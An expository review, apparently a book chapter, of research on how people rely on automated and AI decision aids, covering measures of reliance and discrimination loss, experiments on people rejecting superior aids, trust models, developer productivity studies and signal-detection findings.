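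The inspector in the second row follows the aid exactly as often as the ideal decision maker but gets 60 fewer welds right, because half of those decisions are on the wrong welds. The loss exceeds 100% because this inspector does worse than the baseline. The inspector in the third row follows the aid far too often but still gets 36 more welds right than the second inspector.

Terms such as "over-reliance" therefore need some care. The 2001 norm applies to each decision separately, so under it the second inspector commits misuse 50 times, by following the aid on clear images, and disuse 50 times, by ignoring it on blurred ones. These mistakes cancel out in the reliance level, which shows only how often the inspector follows the aid overall, but they are measured as discrimination loss.

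The ideal decision maker isn't always right either. On the blurred images they accept 10 wrong answers from the aid, and on the clear images they reject 30 right ones. An outcome-based measure would count all 40 as failures of reliance, although no better choice was available.

Guo and colleagues measure losses in payoffs because the reliance level alone doesn't show how much a departure from the appropriate level matters. If the inspector were right on only 51 of the 100 clear images, the appropriate reliance level would still be 50%. Someone who always followed the aid would then rely on it twice as often as appropriate, but would judge only two fewer welds correctly.

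### Three experiments reconsidered

Guo and colleagues applied their method to data from three earlier experiments (2019 and 2021). Their reanalysis shows how the method can change the interpretation of a result, but the data are too old to show much about how current AI systems compare with people.

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Lai and Tan asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. The help each group received ranged from none to the AI's answer with a statement of its accuracy. Some groups saw the answer with highlighted words or example reviews. People performed better, and accepted the AI's answers more often, when they received more information from it.

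Guo and colleagues found that, in all five conditions in which people saw the AI's answer, people did worse than they would have done by always following the AI. The rational benchmark was only slightly above the score for always following the AI, because the AI was consistently better than the people and their judgements could improve little on its answers. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether a person and an AI can do better together than either alone.

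Even the best payoff possible at the participants' reliance levels was below the baseline, so they must have followed the AI too rarely. If they had followed a superior aid too often, the best payoff possible at their reliance levels would have been at least the baseline.

The reliance loss was similar for people who saw highlighted words and for those who saw the AI's accuracy, but the second group had a lower discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people tell when the AI was better than they were. This is a little puzzling, since the figure was the same for every review. The value of complementation was also small in this experiment, and dividing by it makes modest differences look large.

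Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people an AI about as accurate as they were, so that each had more to offer the other. One task used multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, an admission test for American law schools. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the AI's answers with no explanation, an explanation of its top answer, explanations of its top two answers, or a mixture that adapted to the case. People with the AI outperformed both the AI and unaided people in every condition, but explanations did not significantly improve their performance further. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the researchers suspected that the explanations caused over-reliance.

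Guo and colleagues' analysis of the LSAT task confirms that people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision maker would, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all their shortfall from the ideal was discrimination loss, meaning they accepted the AI's answers on the wrong questions. They gained only a small part of the possible benefit of combining the AI's judgement with their own.

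Given this finding, a general warning to trust the AI less might correct how much people rely on it but barely improve their results. Explanations that show people which questions the AI is likely to get wrong could help more. Guo and colleagues caution that the two losses are hard to address separately in practice, because an intervention aimed at one will probably affect the other.

In the third experiment, from *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021), Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether criminal defendants would be re-arrested. Participants saw each defendant's demographics, current charge and criminal history, and gave a probability of re-arrest and a yes-or-no prediction. One group saw the AI's assessment together with the profile, while the other made a prediction first and could revise it after seeing the assessment. There was no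 clear difference in accuracy between the groups.

Guo and colleagues report that people who answered before seeing the AI's assessment had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first might bring people closer to the right level of reliance without helping them choose the right cases in which to rely on the AI. However, when Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more cautious estimate of the benchmark, the group that saw the AI's assessment immediately had the lower reliance loss. It is therefore unclear from these data which order is better.

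They also concluded that people were better at giving probabilities than at giving yes-or-no predictions. Part of that advantage comes from the scoring rule, which subtracts the squared distance between the answer and the outcome from 1. Someone who correctly believes that the chance of re-arrest is 70% can expect to score 0.79 by reporting 70%, but only 0.70 by answering "yes", which the rule treats as 100%. Comparing aided with unaided people within each task avoids this problem, and by that comparison the AI improved people's probability estimates but not their yes-or-no predictions.

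### When the benchmark has the benefit of hindsight

To calculate the rational benchmark, researchers need to know how likely each recommendation is to be right in each kind of case. This is straightforward if there are only two kinds, such as blurred and clear images, and plenty of examples of both. It is much harder with hotel reviews, because no two texts are the same.

In their main results, Guo and colleagues treat the experiment's own data as the whole truth. Their ideal decision maker therefore knows the correct answer to every item in the experiment and picks the right recommendation whenever there is one. They acknowledge that this overfits, meaning that it mistakes accidents of one data set for a pattern a decision maker could have known about, so they present this ideal as an upper bound.

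With a hindsight benchmark, the payoff-based measure has the same flaw as the outcome-based one. In the 93% example, at least one of the inspector and the aid is right on 98.9% of welds, so a decision maker with hindsight would score 98.9%. The inspector can score at most 94.7% using the aid's yes-or-no answers. Measured against hindsight, an inspector who achieved this maximum would have a reliance loss of 37% and a discrimination loss of 35%, and would again appear to over-rely on the aid.

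Guo and colleagues get a lower bound by grouping similar cases and letting the ideal decision maker choose only one recommendation for each group. They use separate training and test data to decide how many groups to form. The benchmark overfits again if there are too many groups, but having too few leaves out differences that a skilled operator could use, which makes people's losses look too small.

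Under this stricter method, discrimination loss was still the main source of loss in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, and always following the AI still did better than the participants in Lai and Tan's. Those two conclusions are therefore more secure than the one about Fogliato and colleagues' groups. The exact size of each loss is uncertain because it depends on a benchmark that lies somewhere between the two bounds.

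Researchers also have to estimate how well people would perform without the aid. People who see the aid's answer together with the case leave no record of what they would have answered alone. Researchers can ask for an answer before showing the aid's, but this changes the task, because people who have already committed to an answer may treat the aid's advice differently from people who see it straight away.

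### Separating what the aid offers from how people use it

In later work, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach from reliance to information. It measures how much an ideal decision maker who knows someone's decisions would gain from also knowing a particular fact. If people deciding whether to take an umbrella already make full use of the temperature, an ideal decision maker who knows their decisions would gain nothing from knowing the temperature too. A large gain would mean that people had left useful information unused. In an online experiment, people improved more with an AI that had more to add to their own judgements. This supports choosing an aid for what it adds to its users' knowledge, and not only for its accuracy.

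Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, divide the effect of an aid into two parts:

actual benefit = value of the aid's information to an ideal user − loss from using it badly

The value in this equation is what the aid adds to the operator's own information. In the earlier example, the weld inspector is right on 84.1% of welds alone and could reach 86.1% with the 70% aid, so the aid's information is worth 2 percentage points. An inspector who moves the cutoff three times as far as they should is right on only 81.0%. This misuse loses 5.1 points, leaving the inspector 3.1 points worse off than without the aid. The 93% aid's information is worth 10.6 points. An inspector who moves the cutoff only half as far as they should loses 1.9 of those points but still gains 8.7.

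Amin and colleagues study the mistake, discussed earlier, of treating the aid's judgement as independent of one's own when the two share evidence. In their model, a weak aid that shares a moderate amount of evidence with its user does harm, but a sufficiently accurate one helps even though the user counts the shared evidence twice. If the aid keeps improving and its users don't, it eventually does better without them. When the two share a great deal of evidence, the aided person is never the best option, however accurate the aid is. This is a theoretical result about people who ignore the overlap completely, so it may exaggerate the harm to those who allow for some of it.

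### What the operator could have known

All these benchmarks describe an ideal decision maker who knows how the aid's answers relate to the truth. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) lists as a limitation that its method measures how much such a decision maker could improve. Real operators may never have had the chance to learn that relationship. For example, someone who judges 20 defendants without finding out which were re-arrested can't discover where the AI is weak.

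Discrimination loss doesn't show whether people reasoned badly or lacked information. Guo and colleagues note that it can come from misjudging either the aid's chance of being right or one's own. It can also come from limits of perception, because their ideal decision maker sees everything relevant in the image, including faint marks the inspector can't see.

In the example with blurred and clear images, suppose the inspector knows that the aid is right in 60% of disagreements but cannot know that image quality matters. The best policy is then to follow the aid every time, which gives 880 welds judged correctly. By Guo and colleagues' measures, this inspector would have a reliance level twice the appropriate one and a reliance loss of 100%. The inspector does lose 40 correct judgments, which an employer could recover by telling the inspector about the blurred images. But the inspector made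 the best decision available and did not misuse the aid under the 2001 norm.

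## Why people choose themselves over a better aid

Students in several experiments from 1999 had the information they needed to make the better choice, unlike the inspector who couldn't know that image quality mattered. The experimenters told them how many errors they and their aid had each made, and most still turned down the better of the two.

The students judged about 200 slides in the camouflaged-soldier task described earlier. This time, for each slide, they said whether it showed a soldier and rated their confidence before seeing the contrast detector's answer.

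After the last slide, the experimenters told some of the students how many errors they and the detector had made. They then offered $0.50 in cafeteria coupons for every correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials. Each student had to choose whether the reward would be based on their own answers or the detector's, and then explain the choice in writing.

Dzindolet and colleagues report that 81% of students chose their own answers after hearing that the detector had done far better than they had. Moes and colleagues, also in 1999, told college students that their aid had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials, and 67% still chose to rely on themselves. Riley found in 1996 that students favoured manual over automated control even when manual control was clearly not the best strategy.

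The students couldn't combine the two sets or pick the better answer for each slide. The best-decides rule was therefore the best policy available to anyone who wanted coupons, but most students did the opposite.

### Three ways to make the wrong choice

In *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce trace bad choices between automated and manual options to three kinds of error. In a recognition error, the operator does not realise there is a choice. In an appraisal error, the operator misjudges how good the options are. In an action error, the operator knows which option has the worse expected outcome and chooses it anyway. "Intent error" is a clearer name for this third kind, since the operator does what they meant to do.

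The remedy depends on why a person doesn't use the aid. Someone who has always run a process by hand may only need to hear that an automatic mode exists. Accurate figures should help someone who has misjudged the aid, but they won't change the decision of someone who already accepts them and doesn't want the aid.

Recognition errors can't explain the students' choices, because the experimenters presented both options to them. An appraisal error or an intent error could. Both would lead to the same choice, so to tell them apart we need to know what the students believed about the detector and about themselves.

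Misjudging an aid or oneself leads to the wrong choice only when it reverses which of the two seems more reliable. A student who is right on 75% of slides and thinks a 90% detector is right on 99% will still correctly choose the detector. Dzindolet and colleagues accordingly argue that use depends on how reliable the aid seems compared with oneself. If operators believe they are right 80% of the time, improving the aid from 60% to 70% gives them no reason to switch to it.

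### What students expected of the aid and of themselves

Before seeing any slides, some students predicted how many errors their aid would make on the next 200 slides. Half expected help from the contrast detector, and the others expected to see the previous participant's answers. The instructions warned both groups that the aid was not perfect. On average, students predicted 14.19 errors for the detector (about 93% accuracy) and 46.17 for the human (about 77%). Random guessing would produce about 100 errors.

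These forecasts make the students' later choices more puzzling, because people who expect a machine to be nearly perfect should, if anything, be too willing to use it. Something must have outweighed or removed this optimism by the time the students chose. The optimism may not be general, since earlier researchers, as Dzindolet and colleagues note, had found people's first expectations of automation to be negative.

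Dzindolet and colleagues suspect that operators overestimate their own ability. They cite research showing that people exaggerate their contribution to a group's work, overestimate how many tasks they can finish in a given time, and are overconfident in negotiations. None of that research involved looking for soldiers in photographs. Students who preferred their own answers to those of a machine they thought was 93% accurate would have had to believe they were even more accurate, despite seeing each slide for less than a second.

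It seems more likely that their opinion of the detector also fell while they worked with it. Suppose a student is right on 75% of slides, the detector is right on 90%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 60 of the 200 slides, and the detector will be right on 45 of those. But a student who doesn't find out the correct answers sees only the disagreements. If the student assumes the detector was wrong each time, they will count 60 errors for it instead of 20 and conclude that it is right on 70% of slides.

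This could explain why students who never heard the totals chose themselves. Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce found in 2000 that feedback about the detector's superior performance reduced disuse, which suggests that appraisal errors caused at least some of it. Appraisal errors are a much weaker explanation for the choices of the 81% and the 67%, who had already heard how they compared with the aid.

### Trust, self-confidence and switching

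The students chose once, at the end. Operators at work can often change their minds, and experience might push them towards the better option. Lee and Moray tested this in 1992 and 1994 with a simulated plant for pasteurising orange juice. Participants ran the plant for two hours a day over three days. They could control each of its three subsystems by hand or automatically, and switch easily between the two. One subsystem failed from time to time.

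According to Dzindolet and colleagues' summary of the results, participants rarely switched a subsystem between manual and automatic control during a session, even after a failure. Some tended to prefer manual control and others automation. Muir had predicted that trust in automation would fall quickly after a failure and recover slowly, so if trust determined use, participants should have switched to manual control after failures and gradually returned to automation. How good participants thought the automation was relative to themselves did predict use.

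Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, turned these findings into a mathematical model. In the model, the operator holds a belief about how capable the automation is and another about their own capability at manual control. When the operator can see how an option is performing, the belief about it moves towards the truth:

new belief = old belief + (actual capability − old belief) / b

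The number b is 1 if the display shows performance perfectly, and larger if it is harder to read. Trust follows the belief about the automation, and self-confidence follows the belief about manual control. Both follow with a delay and some random variation. The operator's preference is then

preference = trust − self-confidence

An operator working by hand switches to the automation only when this preference rises above a threshold, and switches back only when it falls below the negative of that threshold. In between, the operator stays with the current method.

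The threshold can produce disuse even when the operator's beliefs are accurate. Suppose the automation's capability is 0.90, the operator's is 0.75, and the threshold is 0.20. Ignoring random variation, the preference for the automation settles at 0.15, which is below the threshold. Operators therefore keep using whichever method they started with, even if they agree about how good both options are. A threshold makes sense if switching takes effort or carries some risk. Otherwise, an operator who stays with manual control loses accuracy and gains nothing in return.

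Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who ran a similar simulated plant in four-minute trials. Faults in either the automatic or the manual control grew worse over a run of ten trials. Participants typically spent a whole trial in one mode. Depending on the condition, the model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how much they used the automation. In simulations of one condition, removing the threshold for switching reduced this to 6%, and setting it so high that operators never switched reduced it to 4%. These results suggest that some resistance to switching is needed to explain what people did. However, Gao and Lee chose the parameters partly by searching for values that fitted these same data, so the figures show that the model can reproduce the behaviour but don't test whether it would predict behaviour in a new plant.

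### Why an unused aid yields little evidence about itself

People can see how well some aids work without relying on them. Gao and Lee give the example of radar, which air traffic controllers can watch without accepting the information it provides. But nobody can see how well a photocopier's automatic sorter works without using it.

Suppose an operator at first believes that an aid's capability is 0.60 when it is 0.90. If the operator can watch the aid and b is 2, the belief rises to 0.75 after one step, 0.83 after two and 0.86 after three. If the operator can learn the aid's capability only by using it, but works by hand, the belief stays at 0.60. In Gao and Lee's model, even an operator who has learned the aid's true capability gradually returns to their original belief after they stop using it.

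One simulation modelled an experiment in which every trial began under automatic control. All participants therefore saw the automation at work, but they saw how well they could control the plant themselves only if they took over. A low initial opinion of the automation changed the simulated operators' behaviour little, because they soon saw how good it was, whereas a low initial opinion of their own manual control changed it a great deal, because operators who avoided manual control never discovered that they were good at it. A mistaken low opinion of either the aid or oneself can therefore persist when it keeps people from getting the experience that would correct it.

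Refusing an untried aid can be the best choice for a single case but a mistake over many cases. Suppose an operator is right 75% of the time and thinks there is a 20% chance that the aid is right 90% of the time, and an 80% chance that it is right only 60% of the time. The aid's expected accuracy is 66%, so for a single case the operator should rely on themselves. But if there are 1,000 cases to come, and the operator will find out which answers were right, they should let the aid handle the first 50. This loses 4.5 correct answers on average, and 50 cases are nearly always enough to tell a 90% aid from a 60% one. If the aid is good, using it for the other 950 cases adds about 142 correct answers. Since there is a 20% chance of this, the expected gain is 28.5 correct answers, compared with the 4.5 lost in the trial.

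### Experience can leave people wrong about an aid

Even people who use an aid can misjudge its benefit. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the measured benefit of AI tools with what users believed. They recruited 16 experienced software developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers first forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. In most cases, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI tools on it.

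The developers forecast that having AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

These times came from the developers' own reports on each task, so their overall impression conflicted with their own records. This could happen because a developer who has just finished a task with AI knows how long it took, but not how long it would have taken without AI. Randomly assigning tasks supplied that comparison.

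The developers misjudged in the aid's favour, whereas the students apparently preferred to rely on themselves. The developers were free not to use AI when it was allowed, so on average they would have saved time by using it less. But this shows misuse only if time was all that mattered. Becker and colleagues paid them $150 an hour, so working more slowly did not lower their pay, and some may have found working with AI more pleasant.

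The slowdown is out of date because it was measured with tools available between February and June 2025. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe a second experiment that began in August 2025 with newer tools. For the ten original developers who returned, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time taken by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

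METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that might take two hours with AI and twenty hours by hand. Another, whom METR had invited back from the original study, was torn because "I really like using AI!"

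One of these developers was reluctant to work without the aid because of a time estimate, which could be wrong, and the other because of a liking rather than an estimate. Students could likewise have refused an aid either because they estimated wrongly or because they liked their own answers.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants spent eight hours on the same programming task, each using one of two randomly assigned AI models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because the pilot compared one aid with another, it can't show whether people are right to prefer an aid to working alone.

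### Were the students irrational?

The case for calling the students irrational rests on three premises:

1. The coupons were the only thing the students stood to gain or lose.
2. The students believed what the experimenters told them about the two sets of errors.
3. They had no other reason, such as a sense of fairness, to prefer their own answers.

If all three are true of a student who turned down a superior detector, that student made an intent error. The students' written explanations give some reason to doubt each of the three.

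**Distrust.** In one of the experiments, 23% of the students said they chose themselves because they didn't trust the detector as much. If they said this after hearing that it had done far better, they either doubted the totals or thought the totals didn't apply to the ten trials. The ten trials seem to have been drawn from the 200 slides they had already judged. If so, the totals certainly applied, because a random draw would be likely to include fewer of the detector's errors than of the student's. Doubting the totals is easier to understand, since the students had only the experimenters' word for them. A student who doubted them may have made an appraisal error, but not an intent error.

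It is also unclear what the students meant by trust. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude based on beliefs about an aid but distinct from them, while Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman define it as the aid's perceived probability of being right. A student who wrote "I don't trust it" could have meant that the detector would get fewer slides right, or only that relying on it felt uncomfortable.

Among students who had heard that the detector made about as many errors as they did, 71% of those who explained why they relied on themselves said the detector wouldn't earn them more. They were right. Choosing oneself isn't disuse when both options have the same expected reward, so these students' choices shouldn't count as evidence of irrationality.

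Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that these students chose themselves, even though the choice made no difference to their reward, because relying on oneself gives an illusion of control. They cite Langer's finding that people often behave illogically to keep such an illusion. But when two options are equally good, even a slight liking for one is reason enough to choose it. The suggestion matters more for students who turned down a better detector, but for them it is ambiguous. It could mean that they thought choosing their own answers would make those answers more likely to be right, which is an appraisal error, or that they knew it wouldn't but enjoyed being responsible for the result, which is a preference.

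Some students felt that fairness obliged them to rely on themselves. One wrote that "anything earned should be based on how well I did or didn't do." Of the students whose aid was a person, 24 (about 44%) gave such reasons, compared with 9 (about 17%) of those whose aid was the detector. This may be because taking a reward for another student's work seems worse than taking one for a machine's. Since so few students with the detector mentioned fairness, it is unlikely to be the main reason people refuse machines.

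A student who did care about fairness may not have made an error, because coupons need not be the only gains under the norm of maximising gains and minimising losses. If the student valued receiving a reward they had earned themselves more than the extra coupons, keeping their own answers was the better option.

The extra coupons were worth very little. Suppose the student was wrong on 20% of slides and the detector on 10%. Over ten trials, the student's answers would earn $4.00 on average and the detector's $4.50, so a student who chose their own answers would give up an average of 50 cents. If the errors were independent, the student's answers would earn more than the detector's about one time in six, and the same amount about one time in five. Even a student who was wrong on 30% of slides, with a detector wrong on 5%, would give up an average of only $1.25.

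People also have little reason to think hard about 50 cents. A student might have picked their own answers without comparing the totals, then invented a plausible reason when the experimenters asked for one. The written justifications can't rule this out, because students gave them after choosing. Dzindolet and colleagues also don't report how many of the 81% gave each reason.

The experiments show that telling people an aid is much better than they are does not always persuade them to choose it. The results are much weaker evidence that the people who refuse it are irrational. Some students had probably misjudged the detector or hadn't thought about the choice, and others may have knowingly accepted a small loss for something they valued.

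### Telling a preference from a mistake

This defence could justify any choice, so that none would violate the norm or count as "disuse". If a liking for one's own answers counts as a gain, anyone defending a choice can claim that the liking was strong enough to justify it. A student who gave up $5,000 to keep their own answers, for example, could be said to have valued them at more than $5,000.

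One reply is to count only the coupons. This makes the standard definite, but someone who fails to meet it may want something other than coupons. It seems better to count any preference for which there is evidence besides the choice it is supposed to excuse. Different explanations of the students' behaviour lead to different predictions, which experimenters could test.

| Why the student chose their own answers | Which set they expect to be more accurate | If each correct answer earns $50 | If a stranger receives the reward |
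|---|---|---|---|
| They misjudge the detector or themselves | Their own | Still choose their own | Still choose their own |
| They want a reward they have earned | The detector's | Choose the detector's, unless this is worth more than $50 to them | Probably choose the detector's |
| They didn't think about it | Unclear until someone asks | Probably think again | May choose either |

The simplest test is to ask students, before they choose, how many of the ten trials each set will get right, and to pay them for accurate estimates. Without these estimates, an experimenter can't tell whether a student who chose the worse set made an appraisal error or an intent error.

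Raising the reward for each correct answer would show how much students value their reasons for relying on themselves. If a student's error rate is 20% and the detector's is 10%, the detector gets one more of the ten trials right on average, so students who use their own answers give up the payment for one correct answer on average. A student who values having earned the reward at $3 should keep their own answers when each correct answer pays 50 cents and switch to the detector's when it pays $5. If a student says that fairness matters to them but switches at 60 cents, it matters to them only a little. A student who believes they are more accurate than the detector has no reason to switch, however large the reward.

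Dzindolet and colleagues acknowledge that none of these experiments varied the consequences, but they predict that larger rewards or penalties would have reduced disuse. Their wider theory also predicts an opposite effect, in which people with more at stake work harder and may be less willing to leave a task to an aid. They mention interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had turned off their automated systems. The two predictions needn't conflict, because soldiers can improve their results by working harder, but students who have already judged all their slides can't. Higher stakes should only make those students pay more attention to the totals.

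Experimenters could also explain the expected loss to people and let them choose again. Those who had overlooked it will probably change their minds, while those who care about fairness probably won't. Another test is to make the detector's answers the default, so that students have to switch to use their own. Students who want an earned reward should switch, while those who merely resist switching, like the operators in Gao and Lee's model, would keep the detector's answers.

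Asking people to name a price is quicker, but the answers are hard to interpret if nobody has to pay. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep access to AI tools for a month. METR regards this as weak evidence, partly because the answers varied enormously, and some people offered more than their whole estimated salary. Employers also receive much of the benefit of the tools, so an employee's price may not reflect how useful they are. METR suggests that future surveys take away some respondents' access for a month, which would give people a reason to state their price honestly.

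Even a genuine preference is a much weaker excuse when other people bear the loss. The students gave up only their own coupons, but an airport screener who ignores a better aid for the same reason puts passengers at risk.

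## How much accuracy operators lose case by case

The students who turned down the better detector chose once for a whole set of trials, but most operators can decide on each case, weighing the aid's answer against their own evidence. In three experiments from 2017, Bartlett and McCarley measured how much accuracy people gain and lose when they do this, and compared the results with those of the strategies described earlier, from optimal weighting down to the coin flip.

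### Orange or blue

The participants, mostly in their late teens and twenties, sorted samples of an imaginary mineral into an orange and a blue strain. Each sample was a square of orange and blue dots in which every dot had a 52% chance of being the strain's colour. An aid gave its answer first, supposedly after testing the sample's chemistry. The experimenters told participants that the aid was right 93% of the time and that they were free to disagree with it. After each answer, participants learned whether they were right. A random process generated the aid's errors regardless of how the sample looked, so the assumption of independent errors held.

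After some practice, everyone judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid. In the first experiment, 40 people saw the aid's answer and a rating of how strong its evidence was. In the second, 37 people saw only the answer. In the third, 36 people saw the answer, the rating and a running score, which rose by 5 points for each correct answer and fell by 5 for each error. The table shows how far people's d′ with the aid was above or below their d′ alone and the d′ they would have achieved with each strategy.

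| Compared with | Ratings | Answers only | Ratings and points | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | +0.48 | +0.55 | +0.58 | +0.54 |
| Optimal weighting | −1.06 | −0.98 | −0.97 | −1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | −0.97 | −0.90 | −0.88 | −0.92 |
| Optimal shifting cutoff | −0.75 | −0.65 | −0.66 | −0.69 |
| Reporting if either does | −0.52 | −0.45 | −0.40 | −0.46 |
| Best-decides rule | −0.37 | −0.25 | −0.24 | −0.29 |
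| Deferring at the aid's reliability | −0.16 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| Coin flip | +0.23 | +0.28 | +0.31 | +0.27 |

The aid clearly improved accuracy. With the two colours equally common, participants made about 16 errors per 100 images alone and 10 with the aid. Copying the aid's answer every time would have left 7 errors, making the best use of its answers about 5, and making the best use of its ratings about 4.

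The shortfall from the best-decides rule is the most damaging of these results, because always following the better judge requires no skill at combining judgements. It is also less certain than the larger shortfalls. Its 95% interval was 0.00 to 0.49 in the third experiment alone. With all three experiments pooled, the interval was 0.17 to 0.41, which leaves little doubt that people did worse than they would have by following the rule.

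### Ratings, points and effort

People who saw the aid's ratings gained no more than those who saw only its answers, but the comparison is imprecise. The interval included an advantage from the ratings of up to 0.27, and even perfect use of the ratings would have added only about 0.31 to perfect use of the answers. A safer conclusion is that people who had the ratings still fell far short of what they could have achieved with the answers alone.

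The ratings were also hard to interpret. One display read "Orange 2.14". Given how the experimenters generated the aid's evidence, that rating meant odds of about 600 to 1 that the aid was right, while a rating of 0.5 meant odds of 4.5 to 1. Participants knew only that higher ratings were better and had to learn the rest from feedback.

Bartlett and McCarley suggest that people may have ignored the ratings to save effort. Saving effort can't explain why people did worse than the aid, since copying it would have been easier and more accurate. They didn't lack information either, because they had been told how reliable the aid was and could see how often they were wrong themselves.

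Participants did have little incentive to be accurate. Everyone received 10 Australian dollars regardless of performance. In the third experiment, three more correct answers would have added 30 points to a score out of 1,000. The instructions also asked participants to use their own best judgement, so some may have thought they weren't supposed to copy the aid. The points made no clear difference, but the interval included benefits of up to 0.47, nearly as large as the benefit of the aid itself. These results, like those of the coupon experiments, are better evidence of how much accuracy people lose than of whether losing it was irrational.

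### The same accuracy from different strategies

Of the seven strategies, deferring to the aid in 93% of disagreements came closest to participants' actual d′. But participants don't seem to have used it, because it would have led them to answer "orange" nearly every time the aid said "orange", and their response bias (how readily they gave one answer rather than the other) was much weaker than that. Bartlett and McCarley fitted the shifting-cutoff model to the data and estimated that participants moved their cutoffs by an average of 0.54 standard deviations after one answer from the aid and 0.60 after the other, compared with an optimal shift of 1.19.

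Two different strategies can give nearly the same accuracy. Suppose someone with a d′ of 2 judges 10,000 images with an aid that is right 93% of the time. If they defer to it in a random 93% of disagreements, they overrule it only 144 times, correcting 41 of its errors and overturning 103 of its right answers, and end up with 92.4% correct. If they instead move their cutoff a little under half the optimal distance, they overrule the aid about 1,000 times, correcting about 470 errors and overturning about 540 right answers, and end up with 92.3% correct. The second person overrules the aid seven times as often but chooses the cases better, so the total loss is nearly the same.

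Which strategy came closest also matters little, because the answer depends on the measure. In percentage of correct answers, the participants' 90% was closer to the 88.5% they would have scored by flipping a coin than to the 92.4% they would have scored by deferring to the aid at a rate equal to its reliability. The order changes with d′ because it gives more weight to differences near the top of the scale.

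Bartlett and McCarley then fitted more flexible models. One let people move their cutoffs by any distance, and another let each person defer to the aid with their own fixed probability. The two fitted almost equally well, scoring 2375 and 2374 on a measure where lower is better and a difference of 3 starts to matter. But the second model fitted this well only if people's probabilities of deferring were spread evenly between never and always. Bartlett and McCarley thought it unlikely that people would have no common tendency, so they tentatively preferred the explanation that people move their cutoffs too little. Earlier experiments had found the same thing, including some without an aid in which researchers changed the base rate or the payoffs.

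They were also wrong to take their estimate of the average shift as a sign that nearly everyone moved too little, because researchers can estimate an average precisely even when individuals differ widely. If half the group had moved their cutoffs the full distance and the other half hadn't moved them at all, the average shift would still have been half the optimal one, and average accuracy would have been about 89%.

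Later evidence suggests that people mix the two strategies. *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which people judged from numerical readings whether a signal was present, with some groups given an easier version of the task. In the best-fitting model, people choose at random on each trial between moving their cutoff and deferring to the aid.

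A mixture like this could also explain the 2017 results. Someone who copied the aid on one image in five, and moved their cutoff only a quarter of the optimal distance on the rest, would be right about 90% of the time. Their average would match that of a person who moved it a little under half the distance on every image. Other mixtures would fit these averages too, so this explanation is only possible, not established. If it is right, the average hides two opposite faults, because the same person gives the aid too little weight on most images and ignores their own judgment on the others.

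### Too little advice or the wrong advice

Low accuracy can come from taking too little advice or from failing to tell good advice from bad, a distinction similar to the one Guo and colleagues drew between reliance loss and discrimination loss. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates the two with a simple model. Let a be the operator's accuracy alone and m the aid's. Let H be the share of right advice that the operator accepts when their own answer was wrong, and F the share of wrong advice that they accept when their own answer was right. If the errors are independent, the accuracy of the final answers is

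a·m + a·(1 − m)·(1 − F) + (1 − a)·m·H

With a = 84% and m = 93%, someone who accepts two thirds of the aid's advice, whether it is right or wrong, is right 90% of the time. Someone who accepts 45% of the right advice and only 12% of the wrong advice is also right 90% of the time. The first person can't tell good advice from bad and should follow the aid every time. The second is quite good at telling them apart but requires too much evidence before accepting advice. A researcher who knew only their scores could not tell which fault to correct.

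### Bags and faces

People also use aids inefficiently with images more realistic than coloured dots. In a simulated baggage-screening task, Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2022) found that aided performance was closest to what people would achieve by flipping a coin to decide between their own judgement and the aid's.

In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) had people make the kind of check that a border officer makes when comparing a traveller with a passport photograph, with help from a simulated facial recognition system. Across five experiments, they consistently did worse than the system alone, according to *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* by Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues. A review of earlier work in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports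 that most studies find people do more of the task themselves than they should, and that the sensitivity of person and aid together is often lower than that of the aid alone.

Perfect use of the 93% aid's answers would add 10.6 percentage points to the weld inspector's accuracy. Deferring to the aid at a rate equal to its reliability would add 8.3 points, and a coin flip would add 4.5. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers use the second strategy, deferring at the aid's reliability, as a rough forecast of what people will achieve. Given the results with baggage, a cautious buyer might assume a smaller gain.

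### Better aids, larger losses

In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2021) gave people an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The 85% and 96% aids improved people's performance, and the 60% aid did not. But people came close to the optimum only with the 60% aid, and their use of the aid became highly inefficient as its reliability rose.

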